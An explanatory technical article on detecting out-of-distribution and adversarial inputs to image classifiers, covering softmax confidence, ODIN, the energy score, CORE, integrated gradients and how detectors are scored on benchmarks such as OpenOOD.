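# Detecting out-of-distribution and adversarial inputs to neural networks by surprise and sampling-based confidence

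## What it means to distrust an input, and how detectors are scored

A neural classifier is a program trained on labelled examples to assign every input one label from a fixed list. In use, it may receive inputs that fit no label on the list, or images that someone has altered to mislead it, and it labels these too. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection and adversarial-input detection aim to recognise such inputs so that a system can withhold the label or refer the case to a person. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues, gives the example of a food classifier whose users upload selfies, which it should reject rather than label as a dish. The survey traces the term "OOD detection" to 2017, though work on classifiers that can abstain is older.

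### From input to label

The last layer of a classifier produces one number for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_N(x)$ of an input $x$ into probabilities:

$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The label is the class with the largest probability, and that probability is the softmax confidence, or maximum softmax probability (MSP). Suppose a classifier of cats, dogs and horses produces logits of 2, 1 and 0 for a photograph. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the label is "cat" with a softmax confidence of 67%. If the first logit rises to 4, the confidence rises to 94%. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) say that classifiers often assign high confidence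 to wrong labels because the exponential grows so quickly.

Softmax assigns probabilities that sum to one over the known classes, with no entry for "none of these". It also discards the overall level of the logits, so −8, −9 and −10 yield exactly the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0. Training does not make up for this, because it only teaches the network to tell the known classes apart. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that a network that separates cats from dogs may confidently mislabel an airplane that shares the distinguishing features. They conclude that scores from such a network do not measure foreignness at all.

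One remedy is to add a class for everything else and collect examples of it. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) argue in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* that the possible foreign inputs are endless, and that a network able to classify them all might have to be exceedingly large. Even so, Yang and colleagues report that training on collected outliers can improve detection a good deal, though the gain depends on how those outliers relate to the ones that turn up later. Many detectors therefore leave the classifier unchanged and add a separate test.

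### What a detector may have to catch

An OOD input comes from a different distribution than the training data, and it can differ in its class or in its other attributes. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, imagine a classifier that tells apes from bears. A photograph of a meerkat is a semantic shift, since the right answer is not among the labels. An ape of a breed missing from the training data and a blurred photograph of a familiar ape are both covariate shifts, since the label "ape" still applies but the image looks different. A covariate shift changes only the distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, while a semantic shift also changes the distribution of labels, $P(Y)$. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as separate axes, because the attributes that determine an image's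 class can vary independently of its other attributes.

Whether a detector should flag changed conditions depends on the application. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, count a blurry image of a dog as in-distribution because it still shows a dog. Yang and colleagues agree for most image classification, but not for medical images and other high-risk uses, where they think a model should answer only on inputs like those it trained on. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that leading detectors relied heavily on covariate shift even when they were meant to find new classes, so they easily mistook known classes in new conditions for new classes. A detector may therefore do well on a test only because the out-of-distribution images came from a different camera.

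Zhang and colleagues say that earlier papers did not formally define OOD data, and they offer a definition. A distribution is OOD relative to the training distribution if, for every $\delta$ below 1, some region of inputs and labels holds more than $\delta$ of the new distribution's probability but an arbitrarily small share of the training distribution's. This is stricter than requiring the two distributions to differ. Read literally, it means that images from a hospital's new scanner would not count as OOD if a fair number of them could equally have come from the old one.

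Near-OOD inputs resemble the training data, while far-OOD inputs plainly do not. For the classifier of apes and bears, the meerkat is near-OOD and a picture of a house number is far-OOD. These terms are a matter of judgement, and no agreed distance defines them.

An adversarial input is an ordinary input that someone has deliberately altered so that the classifier mislabels it. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" for test images with changes too small to see that could arbitrarily change a network's prediction. Many of the altered images also misled other networks, including some trained on different data. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, stressed that networks often give the wrong answer with high confidence. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*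 (2026) uses nearly the same definition, in which an adversarial example $\tilde{x}$ is a natural-looking input at a very small distance $\|x - \tilde{x}\|$ from a real input $x$. A common way to limit the perturbation is to let no pixel change by more than a fixed amount $\varepsilon$.

Other attacks change only a small region of the image, without any such limit. *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks* (Jha, Raj and colleagues, 2019) shows a photograph of a yawl, a kind of sailing boat, that a network labels "banana" when an adversarial patch is added. A person sees the patch immediately. The attacker can also print it as a sticker and put it on a real object, which is harder to do with a faint change to every pixel.

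Yang and colleagues class adversarial inputs as a covariate shift, since the true label stays the same. This is correct but incomplete, because an attacker can search for inputs that a detector will miss, which doesn't happen with a shift such as lens blur.

Classifiers also mislabel in-distribution inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore separate the question of whether the classifier will get an input wrong from the question of whether the input comes from a different distribution. Their classifier for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, mislabelled 20.7% of its in-distribution test images, and a perfect OOD detector would accept all of them. Jaeger and colleagues object that most papers on OOD detection give preventing wrong labels as their purpose but test only whether a detector finds outliers. They would judge a detector by whether it flags the inputs that the classifier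 gets wrong. By that standard, a detector should accept a blurred picture of an ape if the classifier labels it correctly, and flag a sharp picture of a familiar ape labelled "bear". The two standards agree on new classes, because every available label is wrong, but differ on known classes.

### Scores, thresholds and base rates

A detector reduces each input to one number, the detection score, and compares it with a threshold. If the score is softmax confidence and the threshold is 0.8, the system accepts labels with confidence of 0.8 or above and flags the rest. Zhang and colleagues use the opposite sign, so a higher score means a more foreign input. A stricter threshold catches more abnormal inputs but also flags more normal ones, so results at a single threshold are a poor measure of the score's quality.

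AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures a detector's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. The area under it equals the probability that a random in-distribution input scores as more trustworthy than a random abnormal one. Suppose three normal inputs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two abnormal ones score 0.7 and 0.3. The normal input has the higher score in five of the six normal-abnormal pairs (the exception is 0.6 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Many papers report AUROC as a percentage.

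FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%. Here papers disagree about the meaning of "positive":

- Liang and colleagues count in-distribution inputs as positive. Their FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that pass when the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs.
- Zhang and colleagues count OOD inputs as positive. Their FPR95 is the share of in-distribution inputs that the detector flags when it catches 95% of the OOD ones.

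The two figures have the same name but can differ widely, so readers comparing papers need to check which convention each one uses. AUROC doesn't have this problem because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, swapping the classes and reversing the sign of the score leaves it unchanged.

Neither measure depends on how common abnormal inputs are, and in use that matters a great deal. Take 10,000 inputs of which 100 are abnormal, and a detector that accepts 95% of the normal inputs and catches 80 of the abnormal ones:

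| | Abnormal | Normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| Accepted | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |

Only 80 of the 575 flags (about 14%) are correct, so there are about six false alarms for every real case. Under the convention of Liang and colleagues, this detector has an FPR95 of 20%, because it passes 20 of the 100 abnormal inputs. Under the other convention, FPR95 is the share of normal inputs flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95 of the 100 abnormal ones. The table does not give that figure, but it would be at least 5% and probably much higher.

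Benchmarks tend to hide the problem because they mix normal and foreign inputs in similar numbers. One OpenOOD test has 45,000 in-distribution images and 49,000 foreign ones. At the two rates in the table, about 95% of the flags in that test would be right.

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) does depend on the proportion of positive cases. Precision is the share of flags that are right, and recall is the share of positive cases caught. When Hendrycks and Gimpel used softmax confidence to separate right from wrong answers on the ten-class set CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 93%. The AUPR was 43% with the errors, about 5% of the test set, as the positive class, and rounded to 100% with the correct answers as the positive class. Jaeger and colleagues prefer the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the error rate among accepted inputs, averaged over all thresholds. A poor classifier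 raises this score, as does a poor detector.

### The datasets and OpenOOD

Most experiments in this field use a handful of public image collections.

| Dataset | Contents |
|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing |
| FashionMNIST | Greyscale pictures of clothes, shoes and bags in the format of MNIST |
| notMNIST | Letters in printed typefaces |
| CIFAR-10 | Small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing |
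| CIFAR-100 | The same kind and number of photographs in 100 classes |
| SVHN | Digits from photographs of house numbers |
| Tiny ImageNet | A reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes |
| ImageNet | Photographs of many kinds; the usual version, ImageNet-1K, has 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training images |

To test a detector, researchers train a classifier on one dataset and take out-of-distribution (OOD) images from another. For years each paper chose its own pairs of datasets. OpenOOD is a public benchmark that standardizes these pairs, and version 1.5 compares about 40 methods. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the near-OOD images come from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and the far-OOD images come from MNIST, SVHN, a set of textures and a set of scenes. For ImageNet-1K, the near-OOD sets are SSB-hard and NINCO, and the far-OOD sets are iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O.

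Much of the design guards against tests that are too easy. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images whose content overlapped with CIFAR. They left out the resized image sets that Liang and colleagues had used, because obvious artefacts made the foreign images easy to detect. They also set aside separate foreign images for tuning, from classes that do not occur in the test, whereas earlier work had tuned its detectors on samples from the test data. In the first version of OpenOOD, the outliers supplied for training shared classes with the test outliers, which turned detection into ordinary supervised classification.

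The CIFAR benchmarks separate near-OOD from far-OOD images by their content. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 varied classes, Zhang and colleagues instead grouped the foreign datasets by how hard they were for existing detectors. On ImageNet-1K, the best method that works on an already trained classifier reached an AUROC of 95.74% on far-OOD images and 78.17% on near-OOD ones, but some of that gap results from grouping the datasets by difficulty. When the grouping is by content, far-OOD images can be harder to detect than near-OOD ones. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, softmax confidence scored 80.27% on near-OOD images and 77.76% on far-OOD ones.

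OpenOOD also has a "full-spectrum" setting for ImageNet, which adds corrupted images, images in other styles and a newly collected sample to the in-distribution data. The detector has to accept all of these and still flag images of new classes.

### Attributions and the baseline input

Some detectors must identify which parts of an input produced the label. An attribution is a number that measures how much an input feature, such as a pixel, contributes to the classifier's output. A feature's contribution makes sense only when compared with the feature's absence, so *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) computes attributions against a baseline input for which the output is neutral. For images, the baseline is usually all black.

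The gradient, the rate at which the output changes with a feature, fails as an attribution in simple cases. Consider a network with one input and the output $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$. The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays flat from there. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so it attributes none of the increase to the input, even though the input caused all of it.

Integrated gradients repair this by adding up gradients along the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$. For a network output $F$ and feature $i$:

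$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example the baseline is 0 and the input 2. The gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so the integral is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance 2 gives an attribution of 1, the whole change in output. This holds in general and goes by the name of completeness:

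$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

If the output at the baseline is close to zero, the attributions add up to roughly the output itself. Sundararajan and colleagues replace the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line. The attributions also depend on the choice of baseline. A pixel that equals its baseline value has $x_i - x'_i = 0$ and gets no attribution, so black pixels get none if the baseline is black.

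Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the inputs, so more than one attribution can be defensible. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 3)$, integrated gradients assign the whole change of 1 to $x_1$, while a method from the theory of cost sharing assigns one half to each variable. Both methods satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either seems somewhat subjective. They argued that integrated gradients were unique under certain further conditions, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that later work found counterexamples, and they offer other sets of conditions that uniquely identify the method. Completeness also leaves the choice of path open, because it still holds when another path replaces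 the straight line, a result restated in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025).

### Three views of the problem

One family of detectors scores an input by the classifier's softmax confidence or another number computed from its logits. Low confidence is a reason to reject the predicted label.

Another family of detectors tests whether the network's answer stays the same when the input is changed. Jha and colleagues sample altered copies of the input, using attributions to guide the sampling, and count how many keep the original label. Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, search near the input for the point where the network's confidence is lowest.

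The remaining detectors measure surprise, which is how poorly an input, or the network's internal response to it, fits a model built from trusted data. The model may describe how probable different inputs are, how far the network's response is from its responses to the training images, or what one part of an input should look like given the rest.

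## Trusting the classifier's own output: softmax thresholds and ODIN

A classifier already computes its softmax confidence when it chooses a label, so a detector that thresholds this number adds almost no computation. The detector needs only one forward pass, or run of the input through the network. It needs no further training, stored training images or examples of out-of-distribution inputs, and it works on any classifier that ends in a softmax. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes the method as a general-purpose baseline that was still "nontrivial to surpass" five years after its introduction.

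One reason to expect a softmax threshold to work is that training raises the probability of the correct class on the training images and, as a result, on similar images. Training isn't designed to raise the classifier's confidence on other images, so its confidence on them should tend to be lower, though not necessarily low.

### The 2016 baseline

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested this expectation on images, text and speech. They trained a classifier for each task, recorded the softmax confidence on its own test set and on inputs from elsewhere, and measured how well the confidence separated the two. Some of their results:

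| Classifier trained on | Foreign inputs | AUROC (%) | Mean confidence on foreign inputs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 95 | 72 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 97 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes | 91 | 56 |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 88 | 77 |
| MNIST | notMNIST | 85 | 92 |
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 90 | 91 |
| Film reviews (positive or negative) | Product reviews | 95 | 62 |
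| 15 newsgroup subjects | 5 other newsgroup subjects | 75 | 65 |
| Newspaper text (parts of speech) | Tweets | 80 | 81 |
| Newspaper text (parts of speech) | Weblogs | 61 | 93 |

The MNIST classifier assigned random noise to some digit with an average confidence of 91%. The AUROC was still 90%, because real digits usually scored higher than the noise. Softmax confidence can therefore rank inputs usefully even when it is a poor estimate of probability. With a mean of 91%, more than half of the noise images must pass a threshold of 0.8, so the operator has to set the threshold from the scores of real in-distribution inputs.

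Detection was worst when the out-of-distribution inputs resembled the training data. The AUROC was 80% for tweets but only 61% for weblogs, which are closer in style to the newspaper text used for training. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried using the softmax output's divergence from a uniform distribution over the classes, and got results similar to those from the largest probability.

### High confidence far from the data

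Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a very common kind of network becomes more confident as inputs get stranger. A ReLU unit passes on positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of such units divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

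Take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$, so that it moves outward along a ray. The regions are convex, so the ray cannot re-enter a region that it has left. Since there are only finitely many regions, the ray eventually stays in one of them for good. There the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha\langle v_k, x\rangle + a_k$, where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed for that region. Let $k^*$ be the class whose logit rises fastest along the ray. Its softmax probability is

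$$p_{k^*}(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \neq k^*} e^{\,\alpha\langle v_l - v_{k^*},\, x\rangle + a_l - a_{k^*}}}$$

Every $\langle v_l - v_{k^*}, x\rangle$ is negative, so every exponential shrinks to zero as $\alpha$ grows and the probability tends to 1. The proof assumes that no two classes have the same $v$ within a region, which Hein and colleagues think is almost always true of a normally trained network. Under this assumption, the proof covers almost every starting input, except those where two classes tie for the fastest rise.

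Suppose two classes have logits $2\alpha + 1$ and $1.5\alpha + 3$ along a ray. At $\alpha = 1$ the network predicts class two with 82% confidence. At $\alpha = 4$ the classes tie, and at $\alpha = 20$ the network predicts class one with 99.97% confidence. Confidence in class one rises after the tie because the gap between the two linear logits widens, even though the input has not become more like class one.

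Hein and colleagues conclude that no processing of the softmax output can solve this problem and that a different architecture is needed. They contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, whose outputs depend on distances to the training points. When an input is far from all the training points, a radial basis function network gives every class nearly the same probability.

The theorem concerns unbounded inputs, whereas pixel values have a fixed range, so it does not apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues therefore measured how much they had to scale up images of random noise before the network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN. Most of the scaled inputs were no longer valid images, but when the researchers forced the pixel values back into the permitted range, at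 least 98.7% of the noise images still received more than 95% confidence on each of the four networks.

They also tried to fix the problem with adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), which trains the network on noise images alongside the real ones. For each noise image, ACET searches nearby for the image to which the network assigns the highest confidence, and trains the network to lower that confidence. The table gives the AUROC of softmax confidence for CIFAR-10 networks.

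| Abnormal inputs | Ordinary training | ACET |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.850 | 0.981 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.856 | 0.852 |
| Noise | 0.827 | 1.000 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 0.035 | 0.999 |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 images | 0.034 | 0.512 |

ACET fixed the problem for noise and helped with house numbers, but it did not help with CIFAR-100, whose images look much like those of CIFAR-10. The last row shows that the same threshold would not also catch attacks. With ordinary training, an adversarial image had higher confidence than a normal image in about 97% of pairs, so a confidence threshold would reject normal images before attacked ones. ACET only reduced this to chance level. The attack was fairly strong, since it could change each pixel by up to a tenth of the full range.

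### How ODIN works

ODIN (Out-of-DIstribution detector for Neural networks) is the attempt of Liang and colleagues to get more from the same trained classifier. It leaves the network as it is and changes how the detector computes the confidence. For each image it takes three steps:

1. Run the image through the network, divide the logits by a number $T$, called the temperature, and compute the largest softmax probability.
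2. Compute the gradient of the logarithm of that probability with respect to the pixels, and move every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises it.
3. Run the altered image through the network, compute the largest probability at the same temperature, and accept the image if the result is above a threshold.

An accepted image gets the label the network gave the original image, so ODIN never changes a prediction. The method requires a second forward pass, plus one backward pass to compute the gradient.

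Temperature scaling replaces the ordinary softmax with

$$S_i(x;T) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{f_j(x)/T}}$$

A network trains at $T = 1$, and ODIN typically uses $T = 1000$. Take logits of 10, 6 and 1. At $T = 1$ the largest probability is $1/(1 + e^{-4} + e^{-9})$, or 0.982. At $T = 1000$ the scaled logits are 0.010, 0.006 and 0.001, which are almost equal, and the largest probability is 0.335, barely above one third. All other inputs end up close to one third too, but the small differences that remain put them in a new order. For large $T$ the approximation that Liang and colleagues derive simplifies to

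$$S_{\max}(x;T) \approx \frac{1}{N}\left(1 + \frac{f_{\max}(x) - \bar f(x)}{T}\right)$$

where $\bar f(x)$ is the mean of the logits. In the example the mean is 5.67 and the gap 4.33, and the formula gives 0.3348. The ranking at high temperature thus depends on the gap between the top logit and the mean logit, while at $T = 1$ it depends mostly on the gap between the top logit and its closest rivals.

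This can reverse the order of two inputs. Compare the logits (10, 6, 1) with (10, 5, 5):

| Logits | Confidence at $T=1$ | Top logit minus mean | Confidence at $T=1000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 6, 1 | 0.982 | 4.33 | 0.3348 |
| 10, 5, 5 | 0.987 | 3.33 | 0.3344 |

Liang and colleagues found that in-distribution and out-of-distribution images tend to differ in this way. For a photograph of a dog from CIFAR-10, the logit for "cat" was close behind the one for "dog", while those for vehicles were far below. For an image from Tiny ImageNet, one logit was high and the rest lay close together. In an ordinary softmax, the close "cat" logit lowers the dog photograph's score. At a high temperature, the low vehicle logits do more to raise it. Increasing the temperature beyond about 100 made little difference.

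The pixel change in the second step is

$$\tilde x = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log S_{\max}(x;T)\big)$$

ODIN uses the sign of a gradient to make the network more confident in whatever label it has already chosen, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues had used it to reduce confidence in the right label. To a first approximation, the logarithm of the score rises by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. Suppose a normal image and a foreign one both have a confidence of 0.80 at $T = 1$, and these sums are 50 and 20 respectively. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the confidences rise to about 0.84 and 0.82, so the scores now differ. This step helps ODIN only if normal images have the larger gradients. Liang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 images had larger gradients than images from most of their foreign sets, including when they compared images with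 equal scores. No theorem guarantees that this holds for other networks and datasets.

At a high temperature, ODIN's two changes combine to rank images approximately by $g(x) + \varepsilon\lVert\nabla g(x)\rVert_1$, where $g(x)$ is the gap between the top logit and the mean logit. The second term is larger when the gap can rise more steeply. The argument about ReLU networks applies to both terms. In the two-class example above, a temperature of 1000 only raises the $\alpha$ at which confidence reaches 99.97% from 20 to about 16,000. Hein and colleagues also note that ODIN's pixel change already moves toward higher confidence.

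### ODIN's original results and its tuning

Liang and colleagues reported large improvements. The figures below are for DenseNet, a convolutional network. FPR95 is the share of out-of-distribution images the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of in-distribution images.

| Trained on | Foreign images | FPR95, softmax → ODIN (%) | AUROC, softmax → ODIN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 34.7 → 4.3 | 95.3 → 99.1 |
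| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet, resized | 40.8 → 7.5 | 94.1 → 98.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 57.1 → 47.2 | 89.0 → 89.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 67.8 → 17.3 | 83.0 → 97.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet, resized | 82.2 → 44.3 | 70.4 → 90.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 95.4 → 0.2 | 81.8 → 99.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 81.8 → 81.4 | 76.1 → 76.7 |

The gains also depended on the network. On a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN lowered the FPR95 for cropped Tiny ImageNet images only from 38.9% to 23.4%.

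These numbers need a serious qualification, because ODIN was tuned on samples from the distributions it was supposed to detect. For each foreign dataset, Liang and colleagues set aside 1,000 images to choose among ten temperatures and 21 values of $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 0.004. A deployed system does not have such samples, and the softmax baseline used none.

Liang and colleagues anticipated the objection by tuning ODIN's settings on one OOD dataset and testing them on others. The settings mostly carried over. At worst, tuning on a different dataset roughly doubled the FPR95 for resized Tiny ImageNet images, from 7.5% to 14.9%, still far below the baseline's 40.7%. But the check used only noise and images plainly unlike CIFAR-10, so it does not show that the settings suit near-OOD images.

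Another experiment by Liang and colleagues suggests that the best settings for ODIN depend on the foreign inputs used to tune it. They trained a DenseNet on 80 of the classes in CIFAR-100 and used the other 20 as foreign. Tuning for cropped Tiny ImageNet images chose $T = 1000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.002$. Tuning for the 20 held-out classes chose $T = 1$, which means no temperature scaling, and an $\varepsilon$ one tenth as large. These last settings nearly disable ODIN, and the FPR95 fell only from 84.1% to 81.1%.

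### What later tests found

Chen and colleagues compared detectors on the OpenOOD benchmark in 2025, using ResNet-18, a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives FPR95, then AUROC, in percent. The last column is for the energy score, a successor explained below.

| Foreign images | Softmax | ODIN | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (near) | 53.08 / 87.19 | 77.00 / 82.18 | 66.60 / 86.36 |
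| Tiny ImageNet (near) | 43.27 / 88.87 | 75.38 / 83.55 | 56.08 / 88.80 |
| MNIST (far) | 23.64 / 92.63 | 23.82 / 95.24 | 24.99 / 94.32 |
| SVHN (far) | 25.82 / 91.46 | 68.61 / 84.58 | 35.12 / 91.79 |
| Textures (far) | 34.96 / 89.89 | 67.70 / 86.94 | 51.82 / 89.47 |
| Scenes (far) | 42.47 / 88.92 | 70.34 / 85.07 | 54.85 / 89.25 |

OpenOOD counts foreign images as positive, so to catch 95% of CIFAR-100 images, softmax confidence must flag 53% of the normal images and ODIN 77%, which is too many for either to be usable. These figures can't be compared with the FPR95 of Liang and colleagues, who counted normal images as positive, but the AUROC values can. ODIN raised the AUROC for CIFAR-100 images from 89.0% to 89.8% in Liang and colleagues' 2017 test, but lowered it from 87.19% to 82.18% in OpenOOD's 2025 test. The two tests used different networks and different tuning. OpenOOD supplies a validation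 set for choosing a detector's settings, while Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN separately for each foreign dataset.

Chen and colleagues attribute the loss to the direction of the pixel change, which raises the classifier's confidence. An image of a familiar class often already has a confidence close to 1, so the change can raise it only slightly. A near-OOD image may have a confidence of 0.8 because it shares many features with one of the known classes. A small change strengthens those features and brings its confidence closer to that of the familiar image.

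The mathematics supports this account at $T = 1$. The gradient of the log-probability of the top class $k$ is

$$\nabla_x \log p_k = \sum_j p_j\,(\nabla_x f_k - \nabla_x f_j)$$

When $p_k$ is close to 1, all the other $p_j$ are close to 0 and the gradient almost vanishes, so the scores of confident images barely change. At $T = 1000$ the probabilities are all nearly equal, which removes this limit. If ODIN still fails, the gap between the top logit and the mean must either be easier to raise on the foreign images than on the normal ones, or separate them poorly from the start.

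The explanation is also incomplete, because whether ODIN helps evidently depends on the classifier and its settings as well as on how much the images differ from the training data. ODIN did badly on SVHN, textures and scenes, which are far-OOD for this network, and helped only with MNIST, where the AUROC rose while the FPR95 stayed the same. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, the results were closer to the pattern Chen and colleagues describe. ODIN raised the average AUROC on far-OOD images from 77.76% to 79.28% and lowered it slightly on near-OOD images, from 80.27% to 79.90%. Chen and colleagues' own method, PRO, changes the pixels to lower the score.

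### The energy score and Generalized ODIN

Softmax discards the overall level of the logits, and the energy score restores it. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) proposes, in place of the largest probability, the negative energy

$$-E(x) = \log\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{f_j(x)}$$

with higher values for more familiar inputs. The logits 2, 1 and 0 give a negative energy of 2.41, while −8, −9 and −10 give −7.59, though their softmax probabilities are identical. The two scores are closely related:

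$$\log p_{\max}(x) = f_{\max}(x) - \log\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{f_j(x)}$$

Softmax confidence thus depends only on the difference between the negative energy and the top logit. If familiar images have high top logits, the subtraction discards useful evidence. In one example from the paper, a normal image and an SVHN image had softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11. The energy score takes no more computation than softmax confidence and requires no pixel changes.

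The energy score is still vulnerable to the ReLU problem. If the fastest-growing logit on a ray increases without limit, so does the negative energy, and the detector accepts the input. But if all the logits fall along the ray, the negative energy falls too and the detector flags the input, even though softmax confidence would still tend to 1.

The paper presents energy as a better score than softmax, but in later tests its advantage was small and uneven. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues on CIFAR-10, energy had an average AUROC of 90.00% and softmax 89.83%, but energy had a worse average FPR95, at 48.24% against 37.21% for softmax. On CIFAR-100, energy did better on both measures for far-OOD images. For near-OOD images, its AUROC was slightly better and its FPR95 slightly worse.

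*Generalized ODIN* (2020) points out that the original ODIN procedure chose a separate $\varepsilon$ for every foreign dataset in the benchmark, using a validation set that was half foreign. The new method selects $\varepsilon$ without any foreign data. It also replaces the fixed temperature with a learned function $g(x)$, which gives each input its own temperature. This removes the unfair advantage in tuning, but it gives up one of the attractions of reading the output alone, because an existing classifier must first learn $g(x)$.

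### Output scores in 2026

In *CORE*, Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026) compared three output-based scores (softmax confidence, energy and the largest logit) with 13 other detectors and their own new method, on five combinations of network and training data. They did not test ODIN. The table shows AUROC in percent, averaged over eight foreign datasets. ViT and Swin are transformers, a newer architecture than the convolutional networks in the other columns.

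| Score | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ViT, ImageNet | Swin, ImageNet | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 78.2 | 74.4 | 78.8 | 79.9 | 85.0 | 79.2 |
| Energy | 80.3 | 77.2 | 82.0 | 79.3 | 84.0 | 80.6 |
| Largest logit | 80.2 | 77.2 | 82.2 | 80.4 | 85.2 | 81.0 |
| CORE | 82.1 | 80.8 | 86.7 | 84.3 | 90.7 | 84.9 |

The output scores were seldom the best, but as a group they were the most consistent across architectures. A detector that measures the distance to the nearest training images had an AUROC of 81.5% on ResNet-18 but 44.8%, worse than chance, on ViT. Part of this drop came from giving it only 1% of the ImageNet training data. With all of the data, its AUROC on ViT was 77.8%. The energy score, which uses none of those images, reached 79.3%. Someone choosing a detector without knowing which out-of-distribution inputs will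 arrive has good reason to start with the output scores.

CORE also shows that the output omits some of the information in the features. The last layer of a classifier takes a list of numbers $z$, the features, and computes the logit of each class $c$ as $w_c \cdot z$, where $w_c$ is a fixed list of weights. Yang, Kim and Bahk split $z$ into a part that points along the weights of the predicted class and a residual at right angles to it. Take a classifier with two features and two classes, whose weights are $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$. The features $(3, 4)$ and $(3, -4)$ both produce logits of 3 and −3, so any score computed from the output alone is the same for both inputs. But their residuals, $(0, 4)$ and $(0, -4)$, point in opposite directions. If the training images of the predicted class all have residuals like $(0, 4)$, only the input with the residual $(0, -4)$ looks unusual.

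CORE records the average direction of the residual for each class, using about 13 training images per class for ImageNet and the full training set for CIFAR-100. For a new input, it computes the cosine between the residual and the average direction of the predicted class, puts this cosine and the energy score on a common scale, and adds them. The residual alone had a mean AUROC of 81.3%, about the same as energy, and together they reached 84.9%, so the two detect partly different inputs. Unlike a pure output score, CORE uses an inner layer and needs some training data, as does the Mahalanobis distance, which a later section describes.

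Yang, Kim and Bahk's evidence does not fully support their claim that the two components fail almost independently because they come from orthogonal subspaces. The residual is orthogonal only to the weights of the predicted class, so it can still affect the logits of the other classes and therefore the energy. The measured correlation between the components was low but not zero, at 0.30 in one setting and 0.40 in another.

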